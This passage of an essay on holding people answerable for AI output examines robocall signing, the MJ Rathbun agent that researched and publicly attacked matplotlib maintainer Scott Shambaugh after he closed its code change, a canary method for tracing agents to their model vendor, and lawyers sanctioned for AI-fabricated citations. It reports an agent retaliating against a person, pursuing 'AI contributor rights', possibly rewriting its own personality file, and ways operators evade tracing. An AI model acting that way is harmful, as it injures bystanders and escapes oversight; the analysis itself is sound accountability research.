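Still, a signature that identifies the first carrier could let investigators skip the carriers in between. A false A grade is also useful evidence, since the carrier that gave it can hardly deny having done so. Lingo was penalized for its signatures. Carriers can also record which signers send bad traffic and treat their calls with more suspicion, whatever the grade.

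These benefits depend on the signature coming from a company that handled the call. In some of the 2025 traces, the signer was not in the call's path, and about 45 traces involved spoofed calls that carried an A-level attestation from a hacked calling platform. The Industry Traceback Group opened 3,606 traces in 2024. One trace can expose a campaign of millions of calls, but most robocallers can probably expect that nobody will trace their calls.

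### How far the comparison reaches AI agents

The FCC could threaten to cut Lingo off from the rest of the American telephone network within two days. No regulator has that power over websites, and an operator blocked by one site can go to another. If signing has produced uneven results even when backed by a regulator, certificates and fines, a voluntary scheme for agents seems unlikely to do better against people who want to evade it.

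An A attestation also covers a fairly simple fact, whether a customer may use a number, which a carrier can often check in its own records. The gym would have needed to know whether Andrew wanted a stranger's reservation cancelled, which no registry records.

Kramer also knew what his calls would say, whereas Andrew learned of the cancellation only afterwards. Because of this difference, the fact that signatures failed to stop determined fraudsters is weak evidence about well-meaning operators.

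Lingo is a closer match for a company that hosts agents and signs requests for customers it barely knows. But Lingo had no routine way to know what was said on the calls it carried. A hosting company that also runs the model processes the customer's instructions and the agent's planned actions, so it could stop a cancellation before signing the request.

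## The anonymous operator of the agent MJ Rathbun

The person who ran MJ Rathbun, an AI agent that publicly attacked a volunteer programmer in February 2026, has come forward only anonymously, whereas investigators found the man behind the New Hampshire calls in 17 days. The operator had little reason to expect discovery and later described how they had supervised the agent, so the case is a good one for asking what would have changed if their name had been known.

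### A refused code change

The agent ran on OpenClaw, like Andrew's, and had an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and propose changes to one another's projects. Around 10 February it proposed a small change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, replacing one function with a faster one in three places. According to the agent's own log of the episode, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), this cut the running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, thought the proposal was clearly AI-generated.

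Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, closed the proposal with a note that the task was for human contributors. He gives two reasons in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, his series of blog posts about the case. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code because volunteers have to review every submission. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than the change itself would have taken him. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth accepting, whoever wrote it.

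The agent then searched Shambaugh's record of contributions and found that matplotlib had accepted similar speed-ups from him, including one of 25%. It published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, naming him and accusing him of hypocrisy and insecurity, and linked to the post from the closed proposal. All this took two hours from the original submission, according to Rathbun's account, which has the heading "Counterattack" for this part and includes documenting future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights" among the next steps.

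The agent published an apology, *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, within about two days. DeepakNess, a blogger who followed the story, quotes the agent's promise to read projects' policies before contributing. The attack stayed online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its blog but not to his account or the full discussion.

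### How the operator supervised the agent

The operator came forward in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts to keep it away from their personal data, and had switched it between models from several vendors so that no single vendor saw everything it did.

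In the statement Shambaugh published, the operator says they told the agent to schedule its own work, which included checking GitHub for mentions, finding projects, proposing fixes and answering comments. The agent also kept a blog so the operator could read about its work instead of receiving messages. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

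The operator denies ordering the attack and says they did not read the post before it was published. They also wrote "I did tell it what to say" in their statement, but the sentence comes between two denials and is probably missing a "not". When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator has not explained why. Shambaugh then asked the operator to shut it down, and the account became inactive.

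The operator supervised the agent to some extent. They limited what it could access on their computer, but not what it could publish. They monitored it through the blog, where they could see a post only once the public could too.

Review would have taken little effort, because the agent was already bringing comments to the operator. Confirmation prompts would probably not have helped much, because the operator had told the agent to stop asking.

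The operator did take care to protect their own data. A leak was the one harm that would have fallen on them, so this fits the economic account, in which people guard against the losses they expect to bear. But it also fits a simpler explanation, that most people worry about software leaking private files and hardly anyone had considered that it might publish an attack on a stranger.

### Who decided to attack

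Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent.

His case for the 75% begins with the agent's GitHub activity, which continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack coming eight hours in. The research and the long posts appeared faster than a person could have produced them by hand, and they contained obvious factual errors. Their style is typical of AI text, whereas the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to make trouble.

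That 75% covers two possibilities. The operator may have written a combative personality file, the plain-English document that tells an OpenClaw agent how to behave. Or the agent may have made the file more combative itself, since OpenClaw lets agents edit it. The opening line, "Your a scientific programming God!", looks human-written, while other lines read like AI text. The operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" and a line about championing free speech were added to the file.

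In support of the 20%, Shambaugh notes that nobody can verify an anonymous statement and that the only available logs are GitHub's. The operator could have messaged the agent at any point in those 59 hours. They waited six days to come forward and may have wanted attention. Somebody also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, though Shambaugh suspects opportunists. In support of the 5%, he notes that no agent was known to have done this before, and he cites a Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

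The man the agent attacked estimated these odds, and they seem fair-minded. But the activity record supports them less than it appears to, because an agent given a single instruction to retaliate would have left the same 59-hour trail. The gap between the 75% and the 20% is based mostly on the operator's word and the lack of an obvious motive.

If the operator ordered the attack, they knew it would happen, and anonymity made it safe for them. It is more likely that nobody ordered it, and that case is harder to judge.

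### Whether a known name would have helped

A post of 1,100 words takes about five minutes to read. Under the formula, an operator who doesn't read it must think the expected loss from skipping it is worth less than those five minutes. This operator may have thought so because they believed nobody could find them, or because it had not occurred to them that the blog might hurt anyone. If GitHub had shown their real name beside the agent's from the start, that would have removed only the first reason.

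Being named might have changed the operator's setup a little. Somebody with a reputation in scientific programming would want to stay on good terms with maintainers, and might have asked which projects accept AI-written code. People also tend to read what goes out under their own name, so "respond how you want" would have been a riskier instruction. But Andrew was easy to find and still didn't check what his agent was doing with other people's bookings.

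The same case includes a second example. The technology site Ars Technica covered the story and printed quotes attributed to Shambaugh that an AI system had made up. The reporter published them under a byline, in a profession that treats invented quotes as a serious offence. Within days the reporter had apologised and taken responsibility, and Ars had retracted the article. Shambaugh thinks the system worked, since more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to be unhappy with. Being named led to a fast correction, but there is no visible sign that it made the reporter more careful before publication.

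The operator kept the agent running for six more days despite knowing about the post and the reaction to it, so lack of foresight can't explain that decision. Shambaugh thinks the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it. A named operator might have been just as curious, but strangers would have been writing to their employer. This is the decision that being named would most likely have affected, although some people enjoy notoriety, and a quarter of the commenters were supportive.

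The operator shut the agent down while still anonymous, after the victim asked, so a reliable way to contact the operator might have been enough, without a name. But people had already been complaining to the agent in public for days, and the operator knew about at least some of the complaints.

### What the operator could have foreseen

Anyone who read the agent's instructions together could have expected it to get into a public argument with a maintainer eventually. Its job was to send unsolicited code to strangers, some of whom would refuse it. Its personality file had instructions to push back, to "call things out" and not to let anyone intimidate it. The operator had also told it to blog often and to document its dealings on GitHub. The file did contain a rule against being an "asshole", but the same passage allowed nearly everything else.

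The operator could not have foreseen this particular post about Shambaugh. Nobody had reported an agent that researched a volunteer's history and published an attack on his character, and OpenClaw had been out for only a few weeks. Shambaugh is struck mainly by how ordinary the personality file is. It contains no instruction to harm anyone and none of the tricks people use to bypass a model's safety training. An operator could have read it carefully and expected nothing worse than a rude assistant.

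Still, an operator can prevent a harm without predicting the victim's name. Only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and a rule against the agent publishing anything about a named person without approval would have covered all harm of this kind. It is fair to criticize the operator for giving a quarrelsome agent a public outlet and then declining to read what it published. Even if the agent wrote the quarrelsome lines itself, the operator could have read them in the file.

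After 11 February, the operator could foresee another attack in some detail. The log, posted on the blog the operator used to keep track of the agent, listed plans to watch for Shambaugh's response and record further incidents. Given those plans, "Act more professional" was a weak response.

### The case for naming the operator, and against a witch hunt

Shambaugh was not anonymous. He spent hours writing a reply on the day of the attack, and the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* says he went public "at tremendous cost to his privacy". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* names him but lists the agent's deployer as unknown. An unnamed operator can also quickly start again with a new agent. If the experiment had gone well, the operator could have come forward to take the credit.

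Shambaugh argues that reputation keeps people honest only if others know whom to punish or ignore. He wants policy that would identify agents, trace them to their owners, hold operators liable and require platforms to enforce these rules. But when he found clues to this operator's location and demographic, he kept them to himself because he didn't think a witch hunt would be productive.

He was probably right, because public shaming is a poor penalty.

 

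The penalty from public shaming depends on how far a story spreads, which has little to do with how careless the operator was. Most misconduct by agents attracts no attention, so an operator deciding whether to read an agent's blog post can reasonably ignore the risk. A few operators face thousands of angry strangers, with no hearing and no limit on how long it lasts. Research on deterrence suggests that people respond poorly to a small chance of a very large loss.

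Crowds also make mistakes. A location and a demographic fit many people, and a wrong guess about the operator's identity would have created a second victim. The commenters who sided with the agent had judged Shambaugh by one misleading post, and people like them would have judged the operator too.

A lawsuit would at least have followed rules, but its outcome would have been uncertain even if the operator had been named. Defamation generally requires a false statement of fact, and much of the post was opinion about Shambaugh's motives.

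As with identity binding, a platform, a model vendor or a court could learn who ran the agent without the public finding out. That requires a way to trace the agent to its operator that doesn't depend on the operator's help.

### Tracing an agent through its model vendor

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Who Owns This Agent?*. They start from the "attribution gap". The victim sees what an agent does but not which account pays for its model. The vendor sees the account and the text passing through the model, but not what the agent does in the world. The same gap made it take longer to link OpenAI to its agents' intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators can close the gap by hand, but each case takes subpoenas, records and time from several organisations.

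Their solution is to put a distinctive signal, called a canary, where the agent will read it. An agent has to send what it reads to its model, so the canary ends up in the vendor's logs beside an account. The procedure has four steps:

1. A victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, which places a canary in content the agent will read.
2. The authorised body notes when the agent read it, and sends the canary and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
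3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window.
4. A vendor that finds matches ranks them, then warns or suspends the account itself or passes the result on for investigation.

The vendor runs the search, so the authorised body never sees other customers' sessions, and ordinary operators don't have to register or identify themselves.

The simplest canary is an exact string, such as a made-up reference code in a support message. The string may disappear if an operator's software summarises or rewrites text before the model sees it, so Chocron and colleagues also designed canaries based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. One such property is too common to identify a session, so the authorised body secretly picks several from a long list, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of them.

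The method finds only an account, and the vendor's customer records for it may contain a company, a false name or a stolen card.

### Detection rates and false matches

Chocron and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic conversations, on web pages from a public archive, and on an agent that attempted 15 hacking exercises on isolated servers. When operators weren't trying to hide, the vendor's search recovered every exact code planted in a conversation or a server response. On web pages, the main risk was that ordinary processing would strip out the code before it reached the model. Codes in visible text survived best, getting through more than 60% of the time even when another AI model extracted the page's content first.

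Canaries made of meaning were less precise. With five properties planted and no resistance from the operator, the results were:

| Setting | Properties required for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The detection rates may be somewhat too high. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more material, and Chocron and colleagues did not control for length.

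The last column matters more at the scale of a real vendor. If 10,000 conversations were active in the window, a 1.5% error rate would produce about 150 wrong matches alongside the correct one. Stricter settings reduce the errors but miss more of the marked conversations. With nine properties planted and six required, the search wrongly matched only 0.2% of conversations, or 20 in 10,000, but it found 79% of the marked ones instead of 96%. A vendor's abuse team could reasonably start with a list of 20 accounts, but posting that list online would be a terrible idea. Chocron and colleagues want requests limited to authorised bodies, logged, and reviewed before anyone acts on a match.

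Searching for exact codes looks manageable. In a benchmark on collections of 2,000 to 13,000 web sessions, search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions, and searching the text as tokens, the units that models process, was about twice as fast as searching it letter by letter. The narrow window reduces the number of sessions the vendor has to search. But 13,000 sessions is a small test for judging large vendors, and the benchmark doesn't cover canaries identified by meaning rather than exact text, which require the vendor to run a classifier over every active session.

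### How the method would apply to MJ Rathbun

MJ Rathbun would have been fairly easy to trace. It checked GitHub for mentions on a schedule, and its operator seems not to have filtered what it read. GitHub's abuse team could have mentioned the account in a comment containing a made-up code, waited for the agent to fetch it, and sent the code to the vendors to look for a match. Once the story was famous, other people's agents might have read the comment and matched too, so it would have been better to do this early or to show the code only to that account.

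Switching vendors would have protected the operator less than it might seem. Each time the agent read the comment, the text would have gone through whichever model it was using at the time, and a single match is enough to find an account. GitHub would have had to ask every vendor, and if the one whose model had read the comment didn't take part, try again after the agent had switched. Switching would have helped the operator more after the account was found, because if one vendor suspended it, the operator could still have used the others.

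Tracing could not have prevented the attack, which came within two hours of the code submission. It might have shortened the six days that followed. A vendor could have written to the operator on the second day, or cut off the model, without telling the public anything. That would have avoided the witch hunt and left the decision to someone who could read the agent's instructions.

Chocron and colleagues tested how well vendors could find accounts, but did not study how operators behave when they know that vendors can do this. Their study therefore doesn't show whether the prospect of such a letter would have made the operator read the blog beforehand.

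### Where tracing fails

The method works only if a vendor has logs to search. No outside company has them when an operator runs the model on their own machine, and Chocron and colleagues put such agents outside their scope. They argue that most capable agents depend on hosted models, and that even malicious operators use these models because they are the best available. This argument is persuasive for sophisticated hacking but less so for MJ Rathbun, because a model doesn't need to be among the best to write an angry blog post. Shambaugh had already observed that open models on personal computers are widespread and not subject to the large companies' safeguards.

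Operators who use hosted models can also resist detection. Exact codes offer little security against someone determined to remove them. Canaries based on meaning hold up better, but in the conversation test, the most effective resistance that still let the agent read everything cut detection from 96% to 19%. This resistance also damaged the agents' work, but Chocron and colleagues measured that damage at different settings, so their figures don't show how much the work would suffer from escaping detection in that test.

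The authorised body must also be able to get the canary to the agent. This is simple when the agent answers messages, but harder when it chooses its own targets, because someone has to guess where it will go next. An agent that does its damage once and stops may never read the canary.

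## Lawyers who sign court filings drafted with AI

An American lawyer who files a brief can't stay anonymous as MJ Rathbun's operator did. The lawyer signs the document and the court already has the lawyer's address, so nobody needs a subpoena or a canary to find out who is responsible. The authorities can also revoke the lawyer's licence. If being identifiable makes people check what an AI system produces, the effect should show up in these filings.

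Since 2023 lawyers have filed hundreds of documents citing cases that do not exist. A language model asked for supporting cases can invent a plausible case name, reference number and quotation. This error is usually called a hallucination. Much of the harm falls on people other than the lawyer who filed the document. Opposing lawyers search for the cases, judges hold hearings about them, and clients may lose arguments that real cases would have supported.

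### What the signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers most papers in federal civil cases. A lawyer who presents one certifies, "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law. The test is objective, so a lawyer who honestly believed a fake case was real but never looked it up has still broken the rule. In 1989 the Supreme Court described the signer's responsibility as personal and impossible to delegate. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court said lawyers must at least read the cases they cite and so confirm that they exist.

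The rule limits sanctions to what is needed to deter the lawyer, and others in a similar position, from repeating the conduct. An opponent who wants sanctions must first show the lawyer the motion and normally allow 21 days to withdraw the faulty filing. A lawyer can therefore file without checking and withdraw the filing only if someone complains. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, argues that this safe harbour should not protect fake citations, and that judges should have more freedom to make lawyers compensate the other side. The individual fines he recorded ranged from $250 to $7,500.

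### Three cases from 2023 to 2025

In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Judge Castel (2023) imposed a single $5,000 penalty on two New York lawyers and their firm over a filing that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. Steven Schwartz had used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against an airline. When he asked it whether one of the cases was real, it answered that it was. Peter LoDuca signed the filing because Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court. Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith, partly because they made false and misleading statements after others questioned the cases. He also ordered them to write to the six judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

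Schwartz had some excuse for the original mistake, because few lawyers in early 2023 knew that a chatbot could fabricate a case. Castel called the circumstances unprecedented. The case was then widely publicized, so lawyers who later made the same mistake had much less excuse.

Two years later, two motions in an Alabama prisoner's lawsuit contained five false citations. The sanctions order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), describes how three lawyers at Butler Snow, a large firm defending the state's former prisons commissioner, failed to catch them. Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points and inserted the results without looking them up. William Cranford, who had drafted the motions, checked Reeves's additions for grammar and typos, then signed and filed both motions. He told the judge he didn't normally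 check citations that came from his supervisors. William Lunsford, who led the group, never read the first motion. He skimmed the second and replied within about 15 minutes that he had no changes.

Each motion had four lawyers' names at the end. One of those lawyers had only been copied on the emails, and Cranford had included another's name by mistake. Judge Anna Manasco concluded that no attorney had made sure the motions were free of false statements. This may be partly because each lawyer who read the motions could assume that somebody else had checked them.

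These lawyers knew about the risk because Butler Snow had warned them all in June 2023 that AI output could look perfectly researched and be wrong. The firm also required written permission and full checks for any use of AI in research, and Reeves admitted that he knew the policy. His colleagues did have some reason to trust each other's work. Butler Snow later paid another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from the group's cases, and that firm found no other fabrication.

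Judge Manasco called the usual reprimands and modest fines "insufficient deterrents". She removed the three lawyers from the case, referred them to the licensing authorities, and made them send her 51-page order to the clients, opponents and judges in all their pending cases. She had to rely on the court's inherent power, which requires conduct amounting to bad faith, because Rule 11 exempts motions about the exchange of evidence before trial. At the hearing, a representative of Alabama's attorney general had said that Lunsford remained the office's counsel of choice, so he seems to have kept his reputation with his most important client.

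In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a defamation suit against the head of the bedding company MyPillow, a federal judge fined the defendant's lawyers $3,000 each in summer 2025 over AI-assisted filings with dozens of mistakes, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026). Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* links one of them, Christopher Kachouroff, and four other lawyers to more than one case each of suspected AI errors. A second offence would be strong evidence against deterrence if the lawyer had already been punished for the first, but her analysis does not give the order of the filings. Another of the five appeared in four cases within 30 days, which probably left no time for one judge's punishment to affect the next brief.

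### What the growth in cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps the best-known list of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The list, which he describes as a work in progress, covers decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It leaves out allegations that no court accepted, and it cannot include fake citations that nobody noticed.

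| Date of count | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| Early June 2025 | 149 |
| 25 April 2026 | 1,352 |
| 18 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 |
| October 2026 | 2,203 |

The June 2025 count comes from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases, a Compiled List* (2025) and the June 2026 count from *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The last is from Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), which cites a public tracker, very probably Charlotin's, and says that 1,264 of the tracker's cases date from 2026.

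The total grew tenfold in the year to June 2026. Charlotin added 39 cases in May 2025, a little over one a day. Between late April and early June 2026 he added about five a day, and the pace stayed at about that rate between June and October. The problem may have stopped accelerating, or Charlotin and his helpers may have reached the limit of how many decisions they can process.

Most of these cases involve people who represented themselves. Up to 7 October 2025, Pfefferkorn found 160 such American cases in the database, and 114 in which a lawyer or paralegal was at fault. The headline totals are therefore weak evidence of how licensed professionals respond to the threat of sanctions.

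The trend in cases doesn't by itself show that penalties fail to deter lawyers, although Manasco argued that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". Police also issue many speeding fines, which doesn't prove that those fines are ineffective. A penalty can prevent most offences and still leave many offenders, particularly when far more people have the opportunity to offend.

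Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey by Law360 Pulse in which 54% of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI for at least one work purpose. The survey doesn't show how many used it for briefs, and a single survey can't show whether use was rising or falling. The United States has roughly 1.3 million lawyers. If only a tenth of them had used AI in court filings, Pfefferkorn's 114 cases would amount to fewer than one per thousand users over more than two years.

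Detection has also improved. Opposing lawyers now know to look for fake cases. Volunteers send Charlotin decisions he might have missed, and he has built an automated citation checker. A lawyer who looks up every case after reading about *Mata* does not appear in the data. Measuring deterrence would require comparing the share of AI-assisted filings that contained fake cases before and after the sanctions became well known, and nobody seems to have done this.

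The tools changed over the same period. The Princeton study *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on the same 92 drafting prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations in the results. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were fake. That rate fell to 1.23% for the best model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, including more obscure cases that are harder to verify. A lawyer who took the same care in 2025 as in 2024 could therefore have filed more fake citations.

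Liu and colleagues also found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was rising each year. They take this as evidence against the prediction that sanctions would make people more careful. But they merged their own cases with Charlotin's, so their count is not independent of his, and it lacks the same denominator.

### Who gets caught, and what happens to them

Solo practitioners made up half of the 129 firms and offices in Pfefferkorn's cases, and firms of two to 25 lawyers made up another 40%. Large firms such as Butler Snow were rare. This is partly because small practices dominate the profession, but it fits poorly with the idea that people take more care when they have more to lose, since a large firm can survive losing a partner while a solo lawyer who loses a licence loses the whole business.

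The difficulty of checking a draft explains the pattern better. A partner at a large firm can hand a draft to a junior colleague who has a subscription to a commercial legal database. A solo lawyer has to check it personally, taking time from other clients, and may not have a subscription. Large firms may also catch more fakes before a judge sees them.

People who represent themselves are a rough comparison group for lawyers, because they also sign filings under their own names and are subject to Rule 11. They bring a minority of federal civil cases, although they are common in many state courts. They still account for more of the database than lawyers do. If lawyers are more careful, being named can't be the reason, because both groups are named. The reason might be their legal training or the risk of losing their licence.

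Getting caught is often cheap. One stretch of Charlotin's list contains 50 decisions dated 4 to 17 November 2025, and 13 of them concern American lawyers. The recorded outcomes are:

| Outcome for the lawyer | Cases |
|---|---|
| Order to pay money | 2 |
| Public censure, or an order to notify other courts | 2 |
| Warning or admonishment | 3 |
| Order to explain, with no final outcome listed | 3 |
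| No sanction listed | 3 |

Even after a court had noticed the problem, only two of the 13 cases had a financial penalty on record for the lawyer. In one of them, the lawyer faced a $3,000 fine and $25,000 in costs, so the penalties also vary widely. The sample is small, and some of the unfinished cases may have ended badly for the lawyer.

### What carelessness costs

*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, produced what may be the largest American penalty so far. The plaintiffs' side cited 15 nonexistent cases and used eight fabricated quotations across three briefs, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026).

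Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), a guide by a company that sells legal data, describes the sequence of filings using the court's orders. The plaintiffs' first brief, in January 2025, cited two fake cases. On 4 April the defendants pointed them out and suggested that AI had invented them. The plaintiffs' second brief, filed the same day, contained seven more. Four weeks later, they filed a third with another six. By then their lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, almost certainly knew that someone might check. This is better evidence against deterrence than any total in the database, because the same named person kept filing fake citations after the other side had caught him.

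Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke fined Brigandi $15,500, at $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fake quotation. He took those rates from the Oregon Court of Appeals, where Chief Judge Lagesen (2025) had ruled on far fewer fakes in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*. Clarke then added $94,704 of the defendants' legal fees, split between Brigandi and his local colleague, for a total of $110,204. He explained that lawyers "weigh risks and rewards for a living", so some might decide that the time saved was worth the risk of a fixed fine.

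The deterrence model can be used to test his worry. Suppose that looking up a citation and reading enough of the case to confirm the point takes $75 of a lawyer's time. If each fake case costs the lawyer $500, checking is worthwhile only if the chance that the citation is fake and a court punishes it exceeds 15%. If the full $110,204 is spread over the 23 faulty items, each costs $4,791 and the threshold falls to about 1.6%.

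A suspension lowers it further. In 2023 Colorado's disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer who had used ChatGPT and then blamed an intern. The lawyer had to serve 90 days of the suspension. Someone earning $150,000 a year, also an assumed figure, makes about $37,000 in 90 days.

But most citations are real, even in a careless brief, and the lawyer has to check those too. The last column below assumes that 6.57% of the citations are fake, the rate the Princeton team measured for GPT-5.1.

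| Penalties counted | Cost per fake | Chance of a punished fake at which a $75 check pays | Share of fakes that courts must punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price list only | $500 | 15% | Over 100% |
| Fine and legal fees | $4,791 | 1.6% | 24% |
| Fine, legal fees and 90-day suspension | $6,400 | 1.2% | 18% |

If the fine is $500 per fake, a lawyer who cared only about fines would skip the $75 check even if courts caught every fabrication, so Clarke was right to worry. With the fees included, the check is worth the money if courts punish about a quarter of fakes that severely. That seems unlikely, since few of the lawyers in Charlotin's November cases paid anything.

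But a lawyer can catch a nonexistent case for about $10 instead of $75, because typing the citation into a free database takes perhaps two minutes at the same hourly rate. That check is worth its cost if the chance of a $500 penalty is at least 2%, which would require courts to punish about 30% of fakes. If a brief contains many fake cases, the first few searches are likely to expose the problem. The $10 check would miss real cases cited for things they don't support, which Demir says appear in 933 of the tracker's matters.

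Lawyers also risk more than money. Damage to reputation is harder to measure, as Lunsford's experience suggests, but a solo lawyer whose name comes up in a news search beside "fake cases" may lose clients for years. A judge who has seen one invented citation from a lawyer will presumably read that lawyer's next brief with suspicion. These risks, along with professional habit and the wish to win, may be why most lawyers seem to check anyway.

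Without the fee award in *Couvrette*, Brigandi would have paid $15,500 to the court, and the defendants would have been left with nearly $95,000 in legal bills. Making the careless side pay those bills brings the penalty much closer to the actual harm. The plaintiffs lost more than either lawyer. Clarke dismissed their claims for good, and ABA Journal reports that the main plaintiff, Joanne Couvrette, had sought $12 million.

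She may not be an innocent victim. Clarke found that she was probably the one who used AI to draft the briefs, and Brigandi says he never used it. Under Rule 11, this was largely irrelevant to Brigandi's liability, because he was responsible for what he filed, whoever or whatever wrote it. One advantage of requiring a signature is that nobody had to work out who typed the prompt to hold him liable.

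Collecting the money has been harder than identifying the person responsible, as it was with Steve Kramer and the New Hampshire calls. Brigandi had not paid the $15,500 by 12 June 2026, when the court ordered him to explain why it should not hold him in contempt. In July he asked the court to drop the sanctions, citing his health.

### Why they didn't look

Liu and colleagues note that lawyers who cite fake cases often tell judges they were short of time. Pfefferkorn describes small offices where lawyers handle a full caseload while dealing with health problems and caring for relatives. The explanation is believable, because a two-minute search is harder to fit in when the deadline is ten minutes away. It fits Reeves less well, since he had colleagues to help him and still used ChatGPT on two separate motions.

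Misplaced trust is at least as common. Schwartz trusted ChatGPT enough to ask it to confirm its own answers, an extreme case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Others didn't realise they were relying on AI. In an Oregon case that ended in a $10,000 fine, the lawyer's office had a policy against using AI for research or drafting. His staff found few supporting cases in legal databases, so they searched the web and copied citations from what looked like legitimate legal analysis, according to ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*. An instruction to double-check AI output would not have helped them, because they didn't know the citations came from AI.

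That defence covers only the filing, not what he did afterwards. Law & Crime reports that the other side told him about the fakes in April 2025, and he did nothing about them for seven months, until judges questioned him in person. Brigandi's response was worse. His amended briefs removed the fake cases but kept the legal claims they had supported, which Clarke called an attempted cover-up. Both lawyers knew exactly what was wrong and had a simple way to correct it. Embarrassment may even have discouraged them from doing so, since admitting the error meant attaching their names to it.

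Some lawyers trusted colleagues rather than software. Cranford didn't know that Reeves had used ChatGPT. He thought he was adding a senior partner's research to a draft, and questioning it might have seemed presumptuous. Lunsford assumed that whoever added a citation had checked it, and LoDuca signed Schwartz's research on a similar assumption. Relying on colleagues saves time when everyone is careful, but it means that signers certify checks they have only assumed were done.

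Courts have tried to prevent this by requiring a second lawyer. Brigandi was from California, so the Oregon court required a local lawyer to take part, and Timothy Murphy filled that role. He glanced at the first brief three days after Brigandi filed it and did not review the rest, so the requirement gave the court a second accountable lawyer but almost no extra supervision. Clarke ordered Murphy to pay $14,206 of the defendants' fees. Clarke stressed that local counsel do not ordinarily have to verify every citation, but must contribute more than a bar number and a signature on the application.

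Demir reports that Texas has proposed requiring signers to state specifically that their citations are not fabricated. This might remind a lawyer who had forgotten to check. But a lawyer who signs without reading could sign that statement too, and Pfefferkorn expects that some will.

It is fairly clear that after 2023 the lawyers could have foreseen that ChatGPT might invent a case, even if they could not predict which one. Manasco wrote that even a spot check would have exposed the errors in *Johnson*. Andrew would have had to imagine that a booking agent could delete a stranger's place, whereas Cranford had five suspect references on the page in front of him and access to a database that would have exposed them.

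### Care after the event

The sanctions led to more care in some cases. Butler Snow announced that it would confirm the existence, accuracy and relevance of every citation before filing. The Oregon lawyer fined $10,000 adopted new office procedures, which helped persuade the court not to impose the $16,500 or more that the schedule of fines would have produced. A fine listed in *Gardner v. Combs* (2025) was reduced from $15,000 to $6,000 because the lawyer had since tried to educate himself. Judges evidently reduce fines for lawyers who improve their practices afterward, but a lawyer who expects such a reduction has slightly less reason to be careful in the first place.

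Software may do more by making filings easier to check. In the Princeton study, GPT-5 with search tools caught 84% of the errors the researchers had planted in excerpts from legal briefs, but it also raised many false alarms and needed about 15 steps per excerpt. Demir tested newer models in 2026 on a narrower task, choosing the legal point for which a court had cited a case. When the correct answer was not among the options, six text-generating models chose a wrong one between 38% and 86% of the time. The best model's wrong citations fell by half when its answers were accepted only if a second kind of model agreed. A lawyer who uses such a tool still has to check what it flags, but that is less work than looking everything up.

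### Drafting tools and agents

Most of these lawyers used AI to draft or research, and a person then filed the document. Pfefferkorn could identify the tool in only 34 of her 114 cases, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT. Cranford logged in with his own credentials and submitted the motions himself, so he could have stopped before the draft did any harm.

When an agent files, sends or cancels things by itself, no person has to sign off on each action unless the operator adds that step. Software could attach the operator's name to every action automatically, much as it signs web requests. Courts require a person to sign each document, and the rule specifies what that person must check. Some lawyers still signed without reading, so a name attached automatically probably wouldn't make operators much more careful.

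## Experiments on making people answerable

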